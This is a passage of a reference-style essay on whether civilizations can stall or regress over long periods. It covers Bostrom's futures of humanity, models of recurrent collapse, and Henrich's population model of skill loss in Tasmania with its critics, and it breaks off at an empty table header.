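# Can technological civilizations stall or regress for very long periods?

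## The claim that a human-level civilization cannot last

Philosophers, archaeologists, economists and astrobiologists study what may become of humanity over thousands or millions of years, including whether its technology could stall or regress. A society stalls when it keeps its techniques for a long period but adds few important new ones, and regresses when it loses techniques it once had. Historians and archaeologists know of examples of both, but whether a whole civilization with roughly today's technology could remain in either state indefinitely is disputed.

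In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, argued that a civilization near the present level will, given enough time, either die out or develop far beyond that level. He set no date for this. He argued that remaining near the present level becomes unlikely as the period grows, so much depends on how long "enough time" is.

### Four futures

Bostrom uses "human condition" for the band of technological and economic development within which human life has so far stayed. Above it lies the "posthuman condition", which a civilization reaches when it meets at least one of these criteria:

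- a population of more than one trillion
- a life expectancy of more than 500 years
- a large share of people with cognitive abilities over two standard deviations above the present human maximum
- near-complete control, for most people and most of the time, over what their senses take in
- psychological suffering that has become rare
- any other change as profound as one of these

Bostrom admits that the definition is vague and somewhat arbitrary. It does not require changes to human biology, and its open-ended last item lowers the band's upper limit, which makes the claim more likely to be true.

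Four families of futures follow. In extinction, humanity dies out and leaves no successor. In recurrent collapse, civilization repeatedly falls and people rebuild it, but it never leaves the human condition. In a plateau, technology levels off permanently within that condition. In posthumanity, civilization moves beyond the human condition, either abruptly or through slow growth.

The upward pull in this scheme comes from Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture. Under this conjecture, if scientific and technological work never effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them. Neglecting a line of research only delays the outcome, because general progress in instruments and understanding will eventually make the neglected technology easy to develop with a tiny effort. The conjecture could fail if some physically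 possible technology stayed out of reach however long people worked at it, or if people never got round to developing something they could have developed.

The second kind of failure is more likely if technology is strongly path-dependent, meaning that early choices decide which later ones remain open. The essay *Are Technologies Inevitable?* gives arguments for and against this. Rich-get-richer effects can help a technology with an early lead keep extending it. But inventors can probably reach the same regularities of nature by many routes, and they can survey the possibilities ahead far better than biological evolution can. The total number of possible technologies also may not matter much if only a small share are useful.

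The conjecture also applies only if research continues. A person can accept it in full and still expect research to cease, in which case it implies nothing about the future. Historical stalls and regressions bear mostly on this condition, because they are evidence about whether people can be relied on to keep inventing and to preserve what they have already invented.

### The odds against endless collapse and recovery

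An unending series of collapses would need an unusual cause. According to *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), it must be strong enough to bring down global civilization but too weak to kill off humanity. It must also strike each time people rebuild to a certain level, regardless of their starting conditions and what they have learned from their predecessors' failures. The earlier paper likens this to a homeostatic mechanism, which would regulate civilization much as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature.

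The argument from probability needs no view about what the cause is. Let pₖ be the chance that the pattern ends during cycle k, given that it has lasted until then. It may end through extinction or through a rise into the posthuman condition. The chance that the pattern survives n cycles is the product

S(n) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Because 1 − x is never larger than e^(−x), S(n) is at most e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)). If the pₖ add up to infinity, this bound falls to zero, and the pattern ends with probability one. If their sum is finite and none of them equals 1, S(n) approaches a value above zero, and endless cycling remains possible. This makes precise Bostrom's proviso that the conclusion holds unless the chance of a breakout falls to zero fast enough. Chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fall too slowly, because S(n) then equals 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero. With chances of 1/4, 1/9,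 1/16 and so on, S(n) approaches one half, so the pattern would have an even chance of never ending.

The real chance of rising out of the band might fall that fast, for instance if each civilization used up resources that the next one needed. The chance of extinction cannot keep falling toward zero. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) points out that a civilization that stays as it is will eventually die out, because the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable within a few hundred million to a few billion years, and major extinctions recur on much shorter timescales. The conclusion is therefore safe, but partly because it claims so little. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom says that recurrent collapse is not strictly never-ending, but a very long run of cycles that ends in extinction.

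How long a civilization is likely to keep rising and falling within the human condition depends partly on the chance that this pattern ends in each cycle. If that chance is 5 percent, the pattern has a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 cycles (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36) and a less than 1 percent chance of lasting 100. If a cycle takes a thousand years, 20 cycles would take 20,000 years, about twice the time since farming began. With a smaller chance of ending in each cycle, the pattern would probably last much longer.

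| Chance of ending, per cycle | Still cycling after 20 cycles | Still cycling after 100 cycles | Cycles until the odds are about even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | under one in a billion | 3 |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

No worldwide cycle has yet taken place, so there are no data for choosing a row. The product also doesn't show how the pattern would end. If every cycle carries a chance u of rising into the posthuman condition and a chance d of extinction, the overall probability that the pattern ends in a rise is u/(u + d). When u is much smaller than d, saying that the pattern will end is nearly the same as saying that humanity will die out. Extinction is also permanent, whereas Bostrom allows that a posthuman civilization could later fall back into the human condition.

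Bostrom raises another difficulty for recurrent collapse. If histories with many cycles of similar population were common, most people would live in a later cycle, but everyone alive today lives in the first. This might suggest that extinction or transformation usually comes early. Bostrom offers this only as a suggestion, and it relies on treating people alive today as a random sample of everyone who will ever live, which philosophers dispute.

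*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) models one way civilization could cycle between collapse and recovery. It simulates ten futures over 1,000 years, running each 200 times. In the model, technology grows by a fixed amount each year while society draws down a stock of resources. When the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, society loses part of its technology and lies dormant for some decades, then starts again with a fraction of the original stock. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run.

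One of the seven futures, named Ouroboros after the snake that eats its own tail, centers on repeated collapse. Society begins with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it first collapses after about 615 years. After 70 years of dormancy, 35 percent of the original stock returns, enough for another 215 years. Each later cycle would thus take about 285 years, and twenty of them would take less than 6,000 years, compared with 20,000 in the example above. The number of collapses depends heavily on how fast society uses resources and what share of them returns. Across the combinations that Blanco and colleagues tried for this future, it ranged from zero to eight in a thousand years.

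The simulation cannot measure how likely such a pattern is to end. Most of its values are assumptions chosen to fit the story of each future, not estimates from past collapses. Its equations contain no level of technology at which a society escapes the pattern and no collapse from which it fails to recover, so every pₖ is zero by construction. Each recovery also restores the same share of the original stock, no matter how many civilizations have drawn on it.

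### What could hold technology level

Technology could plateau by staying about where it is, or by advancing for some time and then leveling off below the posthuman threshold. Bostrom finds the first scenario implausible because humanity would have to have reached its final condition just when change is exceptionally fast. It would also break with long-term trends. He calculated that if growth continued at the rate of the preceding half-century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100.

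The appeal to trends is weaker than it looks. *This Can't Go On*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that growth of a few percent a year cannot continue for even another 10,000 years, because the galaxy does not hold enough atoms to sustain it. At 2 percent a year, the economy would multiply over that time by about 10⁸⁶. Present growth must give way to stagnation, collapse or an explosion that soon meets its own limits, so the disagreement is about the level at which the trend breaks. An economy can stop growing without reaching a plateau in Bostrom's sense. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) is the earlier study that supplied the simulation's ten futures. Three of them have zero growth, and one of those three is a post-biological society well above the human condition.

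Bostrom considers three causes that could stop technology below the threshold. One is that the laws of nature forbid further progress. He replies that known physics appears to permit posthuman forms of organization and to pose no fundamental obstacle to building them. This is hard to dispute for at least some of his criteria, since no known law of physics limits human life to less than 500 years.

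Technical difficulty is another possible cause of a plateau. If progress requires many hard steps, each feasible by itself, difficulty would slow it but not stop it. To stop it permanently, the obstacle would have to be one that people could not break into smaller steps, such as the need for an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that engineers could neither develop by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. Bostrom grants that writers have described barriers of roughly this sort. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety devices make complex systems more complex and so create new ways for them to fail, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier saw a similar barrier in software. But a plateau would require such barriers on every path to posthuman technology, in biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. A variant places the barrier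 in society itself, based on the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's theory that societies collapse when added complexity no longer brings enough benefit to justify it. Bostrom answers that the theory would have to predict stagnation instead of collapse, and that posthuman technologies may not need a more complex society.

The reply about feasible steps assumes that people still have the earlier techniques when they attempt the later ones, and the rest of the argument does not defend this assumption. A society that forgets techniques as fast as it invents them may be unable to complete a long sequence of steps while those conditions last, even if each step is feasible. Whether societies retain their techniques is an empirical question, and evidence about past losses of skill bears most directly on this part of Bostrom's case.

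The remaining cause is unwillingness. Humanity might decide to go no further, or drift into institutions that make that decision for it. Bostrom thinks this improbable because the refusal would have to cover the whole world and last for tens of thousands of years. Also, if a regime enforced the refusal by controlling everyone's motives with new mind-altering technology, that change might itself be profound enough to count as posthuman.

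Even so, he concedes that a plateau might have "a bit more staying power" than recurrent collapse. Each upheaval gives a cycling civilization another opportunity to leave the pattern, whereas a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance could in principle stay at a plateau. If such a system had a 0.5 percent chance of breaking down each century, it would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 20,000 years.

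In 2013 Bostrom had somewhat fewer reservations about this possibility. His example of a plateau is a stable global regime that blocks technological change, and he names ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation as tools that might make it impossible to overthrow. The difference arises partly because the later paper measures stagnation against a higher level, "technological maturity", at which productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. A society that stopped inventing after its members' lifespans reached 600 years would have left the human condition by the 2009 definition but could still count as stagnant by the later one.

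Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using different categories. They distinguish "status quo" trajectories, in which civilization persists in roughly its current form, from trajectories of catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion into space. They admit that the boundary of the status quo is fuzzy, since even steady trends produce a very different world over centuries, so they define it as futures that present-day observers would still broadly recognize. They think such futures are unlikely to persist. Besides the astronomical limits, they cite the speed of current change and the precedent of agriculture and industry, both of which transformed human life. They allow that they may be underrating the durability of present civilization, but consider the opposite mistake at least as possible, because people who live inside a dominant civilization tend to find it robust.

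The two schemes classify regress differently. A catastrophe whose survivors farmed without industry would immediately end the status quo in Baum and colleagues' scheme, but leave the survivors well within Bostrom's human condition, which includes the past ten thousand years or so of farming. Baum and colleagues count this outcome among their catastrophe trajectories, in which the survivors may stay at that level, recover or suffer further catastrophes. Their argument against a lasting status quo therefore doesn't count against a long regress. Bostrom finds it hard to imagine a collapse that humanity survives but can never rebuild from, while Baum and colleagues are less confident that industry would return.

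### Reading the historical record

Bostrom stresses that all past collapses were local, with single societies failing while other advanced societies survived. A shorter essay by Bostrom, also called *The Future of Humanity*, applies this point to stalls. When one country adopted policies that stopped its growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. A world under a single political order would have no competitors to do this.

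The history of recoveries may give too hopeful a picture of what would follow a worldwide collapse, since a local society can relearn from its neighbours what it has lost. It could also give too bleak a picture, because few past societies kept their knowledge in anything like as many copies as present civilization does. Baum and colleagues expect that survivors of a catastrophe could find instructions for purifying water or growing food in ordinary libraries and bookshops.

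Stalls, unlike collapses, have been worldwide. By Bostrom's own account, technological development was too slow to notice for most of human history, and the shorter essay describes tens of thousands of years that passed without much accumulation. People in that era had far simpler technology than today's and numbered only about five million at its end. Their history shows that humanity can spend more than 20,000 years in near-stasis without dying out or leaving the human condition, but not that an industrial civilization could stand still for as long.

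People may stop using a technique because they no longer know how, or they may still know how but find it no longer worthwhile or be forbidden to use it. These cases are easy to confuse in the remains of a society. The Technological Completion Conjecture concerns capabilities, which people can have without using, so an unused technique is not evidence against it. Bostrom defines technology broadly, as useful information that people can transmit through culture. Disuse can therefore lead to loss, because if nobody practises a skill, there may soon be nobody left who can teach it.

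Four questions help establish what a historical case can contribute. What did people stop improving, or lose? How long did the halt or loss last? What mechanism caused it? Did the society recover by reinventing the technique, or through contact with others who still had it? The last question matters most when generalizing from one society to the whole world, because there would be no outsiders to reintroduce what was lost.

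## Tasmania and a model of how isolated populations lose skills

The people of Tasmania had no contact with outsiders for about ten thousand years, so they could not relearn a lost technique from anyone else. Their ancestors had walked there from mainland Australia at least 40,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. As the last ice age ended, the rising sea flooded the land bridge, cutting Tasmania off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The strait grew to about 200 kilometres wide. *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)* (Byard and Maxwell-Stewart, 2024) dates the next contact with outsiders to 1642, when the Dutch commander Abel Tasman landed briefly on the east coast.

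In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist then at Emory University, argued that this isolation led Tasmanians to lose some of their more difficult skills. He also built a mathematical model of how such a loss could happen to people as intelligent as any others. Archaeologists have since applied the model to much of prehistory, though some reject both the model and its account of Tasmania.

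### What disappeared, and when

When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used a toolkit of about 24 items. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, throwing clubs and rocks. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets, sewn bark canoes and fishing spears with several prongs. The anthropologist Wendell Oswalt compared the equipment that 23 foraging peoples used to get food, counting both the kinds of tools and the parts in them. By this measure, the Tasmanians tied for the simplest toolkit with the Tiwi, who lived on two islands off northern Australia and also had little contact with the mainland.

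The evidence that Tasmanians lost skills, rather than never having had them, comes mainly from Rocky Cape, on the northwest coast, where the archaeologist Rhys Jones excavated two caves in the 1960s. Tasmanians had been making bone tools for at least 18,000 years. In layers about 7,000 years old, Rocky Cape has three stone tools for every bone tool, and in layers about 4,000 years old it has fifteen. Bone tools had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago, and early European observers, who recorded Tasmanian equipment in detail, never mentioned one. The end date is approximate, and Henrich's paper gives figures between 3,000 and 3,800 years ago.

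At about the same time, around 3,800 years ago, fish bones disappeared from sites all over Tasmania, although people continued to eat shellfish. Fish bones were already becoming scarcer by 5,000 years ago. Jones estimated that fish had once supplied about 21 percent of the meat in the diet, second only to seals. European visitors reported that Tasmanians were surprised to see the newcomers haul in large catches of fish and refused in disgust to eat any.

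Most of the other items in Henrich's account have left less evidence. He writes that Tasmanians had probably "lost, or never developed" fishhooks, nets, barbed spears, spear-throwers, boomerangs, tools with handles and cold-weather clothing. Losing boomerangs would be regress, but never having made them would be at most a stall, and the mainlanders may have adopted some of their extra tools only after the seas rose. Archaeologists usually cannot tell which happened, because wood, string and skin rarely survive for thousands of years. For clothing, wear marks on some of the vanished bone tools suggest that people used them to make warm clothes, whereas at European contact Tasmanians slung wallaby skins over their shoulders and spread grease or ochre on their bare skin.

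Stoneworking improved over the same millennia. Tasmanians began to make smaller and finer stone tools, and to bring the stone from farther away. Any explanation of the losses has to allow for this improvement.

Some claims about lost skills went beyond the evidence. In 1977 Jones asserted that Tasmanians had forgotten how to make fire. The historian Rebe Taylor, in *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania* (2008), points out that Jones had archaeological evidence for his claim about fish but none for this one. Jones also wrote of a "slow strangulation of the mind". Henrich rejects that phrase because his model assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities.

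Older writing on Tasmania often used "primitive" to judge a race rather than to describe tools. Taylor's book *Into the Heart of Tasmania* is about Ernest Westlake, an English amateur scientist who collected Tasmanian stone tools in the early twentieth century because he thought they could show what the earliest Europeans had been capable of. Westlake and Jones both treated the Tasmanians as extinct. According to AustLit, a database of Australian writing, Taylor shows that both men overlooked signs in their own findings that Aboriginal Tasmanians had survived.

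Aboriginal Tasmanians survive today, and many call themselves palawa and call the island lutruwita. British settlement began in 1803, and within three decades violence, land seizures and introduced diseases had killed most of the Aboriginal population. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart can trace only 311 people who were alive in January 1831, though they think the true number was higher. A limited toolkit did not cause this collapse, since people had lived on the island with such tools for thousands of years.

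### How a group can lose a skill while copying its best member

Henrich's model concerns cumulative culture, which is knowledge that people build up over generations and that no individual could have invented alone. Suppose N people learn a craft, such as making nets, from one another. N is the effective population. It may be smaller than the census population, because not everyone learns to make nets, or larger than the local group, if people also learn from their neighbours. Each person i has a level of skill zᵢ. In every generation, all learners try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation, whose skill is z_h. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few end up better through luck or experiment.

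Henrich's model describes copying with two numbers. Alpha (α) is how far the most common result falls short of the expert's skill, and beta (β) measures how widely the results vary. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak, so the average copy falls short of the expert's skill by α − 0.577β.

Henrich derives the result from the Price equation, a general formula in evolutionary biology that separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect transmission. A property of the Gumbel distribution gives a shorter route. If skill in the present generation has its peak at a, the chance that one person's skill lies below x is exp(−e^(−(x − a)/β)). The chance that all N people lie below x is this expression raised to the power N, which is the same curve moved up by β ln N. The best of N people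 is therefore expected to exceed the mean, z̄, by that amount:

z_h = z̄ + β ln N.

The next generation copies this person and on average loses α − 0.577β in doing so. Its mean skill is z_h − α + 0.577β, and the change from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

A group gains β ln N by learning from its best member instead of an average one, and loses α − 0.577β through poor copying. Skill holds steady when the gain equals the loss. Setting Δz̄ to zero and solving for N gives the critical population:

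N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

The change per generation can then be written more simply as Δz̄ = β ln(N/N*). People improve the craft when N is above N* and gradually lose it when N is below. With only one learner in each generation, there is no choice of teacher, ln N is zero, and each copy is on average worse than the one before.

For a craft with α/β = 7.5, N* is about 1,015. Mean skill rises by 1.37β per generation if 4,000 people learn the craft from one another, but falls by 0.24β if only 800 do. An easier craft with α/β = 5 needs only about 83 learners, so a group of 800 would keep improving it. The table shows the change in mean skill per generation for these and other crafts.

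| α/β | Critical population N* | With 4,000 learners | With 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.87β | +2.26β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87β | +0.26β |
| 7.5 | 1,015 | +1.37β | −0.24β |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87β | −0.74β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13β | −1.74β |

The same fall in population can therefore cause one craft to decline while only slowing progress in another. Henrich uses this to explain why Tasmanians improved their stone tools while losing other skills. Going from 4,000 learners to 800 lowers the expected change in average skill by 1.61β for every craft, but only crafts with α/β between about 7.3 and 8.9 switch from gain to loss. Henrich uses ratios of 7 and 9 as examples and describes the harder craft as improving slowly with 4,000 learners. Under his equation it would already be declining slightly, though this error does not affect the argument.

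A craft is "hard to learn" in this model when α is large relative to β, which raises N*. A craft that everyone gets wrong in the same way is therefore more at risk than one that people get wrong in many different ways, because varied mistakes occasionally include an improvement.

### Population figures and timing

The 800 learners are Henrich's estimate for Tasmania at European contact. He started from Jones's figure of 4,000 inhabitants, left out the children, halved the rest because men and women learned different crafts, and removed a fifth of those remaining as too old to learn new ones. The figure of 4,000 learners is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many people shared skills across the land bridge before it flooded.

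Byard and Maxwell-Stewart later worked backward from the survivors of the 1830s, allowing for disease, lost land and falling birth rates. They concluded that the population before colonisation was probably higher than Jones thought, perhaps near 7,000. In Henrich's proportions, that would mean 1,400 learners, enough for the craft with α/β = 7.5 to improve by 0.32β per generation instead of declining. A craft with α/β = 8 would still decline. Nobody has measured α or β for any Tasmanian craft, though Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would, so a new population figure cannot refute or confirm the model. Both estimates are also for a time some 3,500 years after the bone tools vanished.

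The long delay before the losses is a better test. In a group of 800, the best maker is expected to be 6.7β above the average. If mean skill falls by 0.24β per generation, after 28 generations, or about 700 years, the best maker is no better than an average maker was at the start. Yet Tasmanians were still making bone tools 6,000 years after the land bridge flooded. For the same decline to take 6,000 years, the number of learners would have to stay within about 3 percent of N* throughout, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

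The decline could have lasted longer. The sea continued to rise for another 6,000 to 7,000 years and reduced the land area from 115,000 to 67,800 square kilometres, so the population may have shrunk gradually. The equation is also too simple over long periods because, as Alex Mesoudi notes in the tutorial *Model 9*, it lets skill rise or fall forever in a straight line. Mesoudi suggests making α grow with the level of skill, since more advanced techniques are harder to copy. A craft would then become easier to pass on as it became cruder, and the decline would slow until gains and losses balanced.

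If α is proportional to mean skill, a society that loses learners regresses only until skill settles at a level proportional to 0.577 + ln N. An 80 percent fall in population, from 4,000 learners to 800, would eventually lower skill by 18 percent. Skill would then stall, and Henrich similarly describes the outcome as a new and less well-adapted equilibrium. In this version of the model, people keep most of what they have learned, as Bostrom's reply about feasible steps assumes, but they cannot progress past a certain level until more people learn from one another or copying improves.

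The model also explains why a society might fail to recover lost skills without outside help. A gifted person could reinvent a lost technique, but learners would copy it with the same errors as before and the group would lose it again. Henrich contrasts this with cultural drift, in which a small group loses a technique by chance. If eight of ten adults make barbed spears, chance differences in who learns from whom could eventually leave nobody making them. Under drift, however, someone could later reinvent the barbed spear and others could take it up, so over thousands of years archaeologists should find techniques that disappear and return. The absence of such returns in the Tasmanian record counts against drift. It does not confirm that Tasmanians repeatedly reinvented lost skills, because Henrich expects such brief revivals to leave no archaeological trace.

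### Who learns from whom

Henrich's model assumes that learners always find and copy their group's best expert, which no real group does. He defends this assumption as a cautious one. If skills can decline even when everyone chooses the best teacher, they should decline more easily when people choose badly.

That defence supports Henrich's claim that skills can decline, but not his claim that a drop in population caused the decline. If learners chose their teachers at random, a group would gain nothing from having an outstanding expert. The term β ln N would disappear, and mean skill would fall as fast in the mainland's larger population as in Tasmania. Henrich can attribute the decline to isolation only if learners on both sides of the strait preferred skilled teachers at least some of the time.

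Krist Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, tested how much depends on such assumptions. When he gave skills a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel one, population size still mattered, but less. By his approximation, a fall from 4,000 learners to 800 causes about a third as much skill loss per generation as it would under a Gumbel distribution of the same spread, and growth beyond about 500 learners makes little difference. Vaesen judged that Henrich's explanation of Tasmania still largely held. In a related model of how technology grows, however, the effect of population almost disappeared when learners chose teachers at random, and disappeared completely when they copied whatever was most common.

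Four years later, Vaesen was much more critical. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argued in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. In their simulations, population size was not linked to skill when parents were the only teachers.

Henrich had included parents in 2004. Suppose that learners copy the best person a proportion p of the time and their parents the rest of the time. The equation becomes

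Δz̄ = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)].

The factor p slows the change but does not alter N*. If three-quarters of learning comes from parents, the craft with α/β = 7.5 declines by 0.06β per generation among 800 learners, instead of 0.24β. The 700 years in the earlier example become about 2,800, which is closer to the pace of the Tasmanian record. If p is zero, skill does not change, so Henrich, Boyd and colleagues argue in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that the critics' simulations only repeated a special case of the original equation.

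However, the equation assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average, while those who copy the best expert do. This is hard to justify, since a net is no easier to copy when one's mother made it. If copying a parent also loses some skill, the group needs more than N* learners to maintain the craft, and if parents are the only teachers, skill falls in a population of any size. Parental learning therefore weakens Henrich's result more than his equation suggests, although population size still matters somewhat as long as learners sometimes seek out experts.

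There is good evidence that people learn from skilled members of their community as well as from their parents. Henrich and colleagues argue that the studies cited against their model describe two stages of learning, in which children learn first from their parents and later from others who do better. Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans, and the Hadza of Tanzania and the Ache of Paraguay learn from many people outside the family. Nobody can observe how Tasmanians learned to work bone 5,000 years ago, but it would be surprising if they had ignored their most skilled neighbours altogether.

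The critics make a stronger argument about what happens after skill falls. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a group that catches 100 fish a day with nets. After disease kills some of its members, the group becomes slightly worse at net fishing and catches only 90. The survivors might abandon nets for something simpler, as Henrich assumes. They could also practise more, trade for food, or accept the smaller catch, since they have fewer people to feed. The equation describes how well people practise a craft, but not whether they give it up, which depends on what else they could do.

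### Whether the lost skills were difficult ones

If Henrich is right, Tasmanians should have lost their hardest crafts and kept the easier ones. Vaesen and colleagues argue that nearly the reverse happened. In their view, bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have abandoned, and making one was simply a matter of breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on a rough surface. Long after they gave up bone points, Tasmanians wove baskets, built bark canoes and waterproof shelters, mined and processed ochre, and strung necklaces of pierced shells. They also taught one another many songs, dances and stories, which must have been harder to learn than sharpening a bone.

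The two sides sometimes judge the same object differently. Vaesen and colleagues list making seaworthy bark canoes among the difficult skills that Tasmanians kept. Henrich describes crude canoe-rafts of limited use, which women pulled while swimming alongside in cold water or sometimes paddled with sticks. Without measurements of how hard each skill was to learn, researchers can easily classify whatever survived as simple or whatever disappeared as complex.

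Even so, the point about bone tools is a serious problem for Henrich. People are unlikely to have forgotten how to sharpen a bone. They probably stopped needing sharp bones, perhaps because they had stopped making warm clothes with them. If so, any skill they lost was that of cutting and sewing skins. That may have been much harder than sharpening a bone, but no clothes survive to show how elaborate they were. In 2016 Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for "a separate paper" and replied that little in the theory depends on this one case. That may be true of the theory, but Henrich built the model to explain the loss of skills in Tasmania.

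If the bone tools were easy to make, fishing is the only lost practice that left direct archaeological evidence and might have needed complicated equipment. It therefore matters more than Henrich allows when he writes that nothing in his argument depends on it. The archaeologist Sarah Colley identified fish bones about 8,000 years old from Rocky Cape. Most came from reef fish, such as wrasse, conger eel and leatherjacket, and others from bay and estuary fish, such as mullet and whiting. From the habits of these fish, Colley inferred that people had caught the reef species in baited box traps and the others in traps that held them as the tide went out. If so, Tasmanians once built fishing equipment that they no longer had when Europeans arrived.

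Everett Bassett, another archaeologist, doubted that the Tasmanians had ever fished. He argued that the sizes and species of the fish match what seals eat, so the bones could have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered in the caves. Henrich replied that seal bones continue in the later layers, up to the time of European contact, while fish bones do not. For the seal explanation to hold, people would have to have started gutting their seals somewhere else, or the seals would have to have changed their diet. *There were plenty of fish in the sea*, a recent review of fishing in Australia's past by Disspain, Manne and Lambrides, follows Colley in presenting the Rocky Cape fish as human catches. That is the more likely reading, but the traps are inferred from the behaviour of fish, and the argument for a lost technology depends on that inference.

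Newer fieldwork has not settled the matter. Cosgrove, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *The archaeology of eastern Lutruwita (Tasmania)*, report that after fifty years of systematic surveys and excavations, eastern Tasmania still has no undisputed site from before the Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,700 years ago, while the southwest has many. Archaeologists therefore cannot compare what people across the whole island could do before and after the seas rose.

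People could also have stopped fishing by choice. Harry Allen argued that giving up fish made sense at that latitude, where seals and mutton birds were available. Ron Vanderwal similarly suggested that grease and ochre gave better protection than skin clothing as the climate cooled. The reported disgust at fish fits the idea that people chose to stop fishing, because people who still enjoyed fish but had forgotten how to catch them should have welcomed fish when offered them. Henrich answers that after more than 3,000 years without fish, people would have found them as repellent as any other unfamiliar slimy food. Either account can explain the disgust, so it is poor evidence for why people stopped eating fish. The reports are also open to question. In 2007 Taylor's *The polemics of eating fish in Tasmania* revisited the historical evidence using notes from Westlake's interviews with 95 Tasmanians,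 Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal, in 1908–1910.

Henrich answers Allen and Vanderwal mainly by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Tierra del Fuego lies about ten degrees farther south than southern Tasmania and has cold winds, similar vegetation and much the same foods, including seals, birds and shellfish. The Ona and Yahgan peoples who lived there used complicated equipment, which is evidence against the idea that such a climate made it pointless. They had bows, seal nets, bird snares and several kinds of barbed spear, including a harpoon with a detachable head. They ate a good deal of fish and sewed skins into capes and leggings, and the Yahgan travelled in sewn bark canoes with proper paddles. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took fourteen steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials.

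The comparison with the Fuegians is persuasive against the argument from climate. A cold coast does not by itself make nets or warm clothes useless, and Tasmanians of the last ice age, who lived in harsher conditions than their descendants, had the bone tools for making such clothes. The comparison is less persuasive support for Henrich's model. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had regular contact with larger groups to the north, as the model requires. But they could have had more tools because that contact gave them access to other people's inventions, even if neither people had ever lost a skill. Comparing only two societies cannot show which explanation is right, and comparisons across many societies have given mixed results.

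The Tasmanian evidence supports a long stall more strongly than a large regress. For roughly ten thousand years, an isolated society of several thousand people added few kinds of tools that archaeologists can detect. It refined its stoneworking and survived, but never came close to farming or metalworking. It also gave up bone tools and probably fishing, and resumed neither in the more than 3,000 years that followed. It is unclear whether Tasmanians gave these up because they lost the knowledge or because they no longer needed them. Even if they only stopped needing them, they may have lost the knowledge after such long disuse.

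The Tasmanians had not lost their ability to learn. European practices spread quickly among them after contact, which Henrich takes as a sign that the island's groups were in close touch with one another. They could thus pick up new techniques within a few years of the first teachers' arrival, but those teachers came with an invasion that soon destroyed Tasmanian society.

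## Tests of whether population size sets how much technology survives

Critics of Henrich's account dispute even the basic contrast between Tasmanian toolkits and those of mainland Australia. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology*, credit the Tasmanians with 11 food-getting tools, not 24. The Tiwi had 10, the people of Groote Eylandt 15 and the Arrernte of central Australia 16, so none of these peoples had the hundreds of extra tools that Henrich described. The gap is wider when counted in tool parts, with 14 for the Tasmanians and 16 for the Tiwi, against 34 and 42 for the other two. Four societies are too few to show whether population explains the difference, so researchers have compared larger samples, studied changes over long periods, and run experiments in which they set the group size.

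### Toolkits of farmers and foragers

The anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten societies in Oceania that lived by farming and fishing. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), they counted the kinds of tools each society used to get food from the sea, and the parts in each tool, around the time of early European contact. The science writer Matt Ridley explained in a newspaper column that a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more parts per tool. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The link held after Kline and Boyd allowed for the risk of food shortage and for how thoroughly ethnographers had studied each society.

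Across the ten societies, toolkit size increased much more slowly than population. A line fitted to them on logarithmic scales has a slope of about 0.27, which means a society with twice as many people had about a fifth more kinds of tools. Leaving out Hawaii, by far the largest society, raises the slope to about 0.34, so the result does not depend on that one case.

Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found a similar link among 40 farming and herding groups from five world regions, though two 2016 reviews give the sample as 45. With all quantities on logarithmic scales, population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of kinds of tools and 39 percent of the variation in the total number of tool parts. Rainfall and temperature, which the researchers used to estimate the risk of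 food shortage, had no significant effect.

By 2016, eight studies had tested population size against at least one other possible cause. The two studies of food producers found a link with population size, while the six studies of hunter-gatherers found none.

| Societies compared | What researchers counted or traced | Link with population | Other cause they favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
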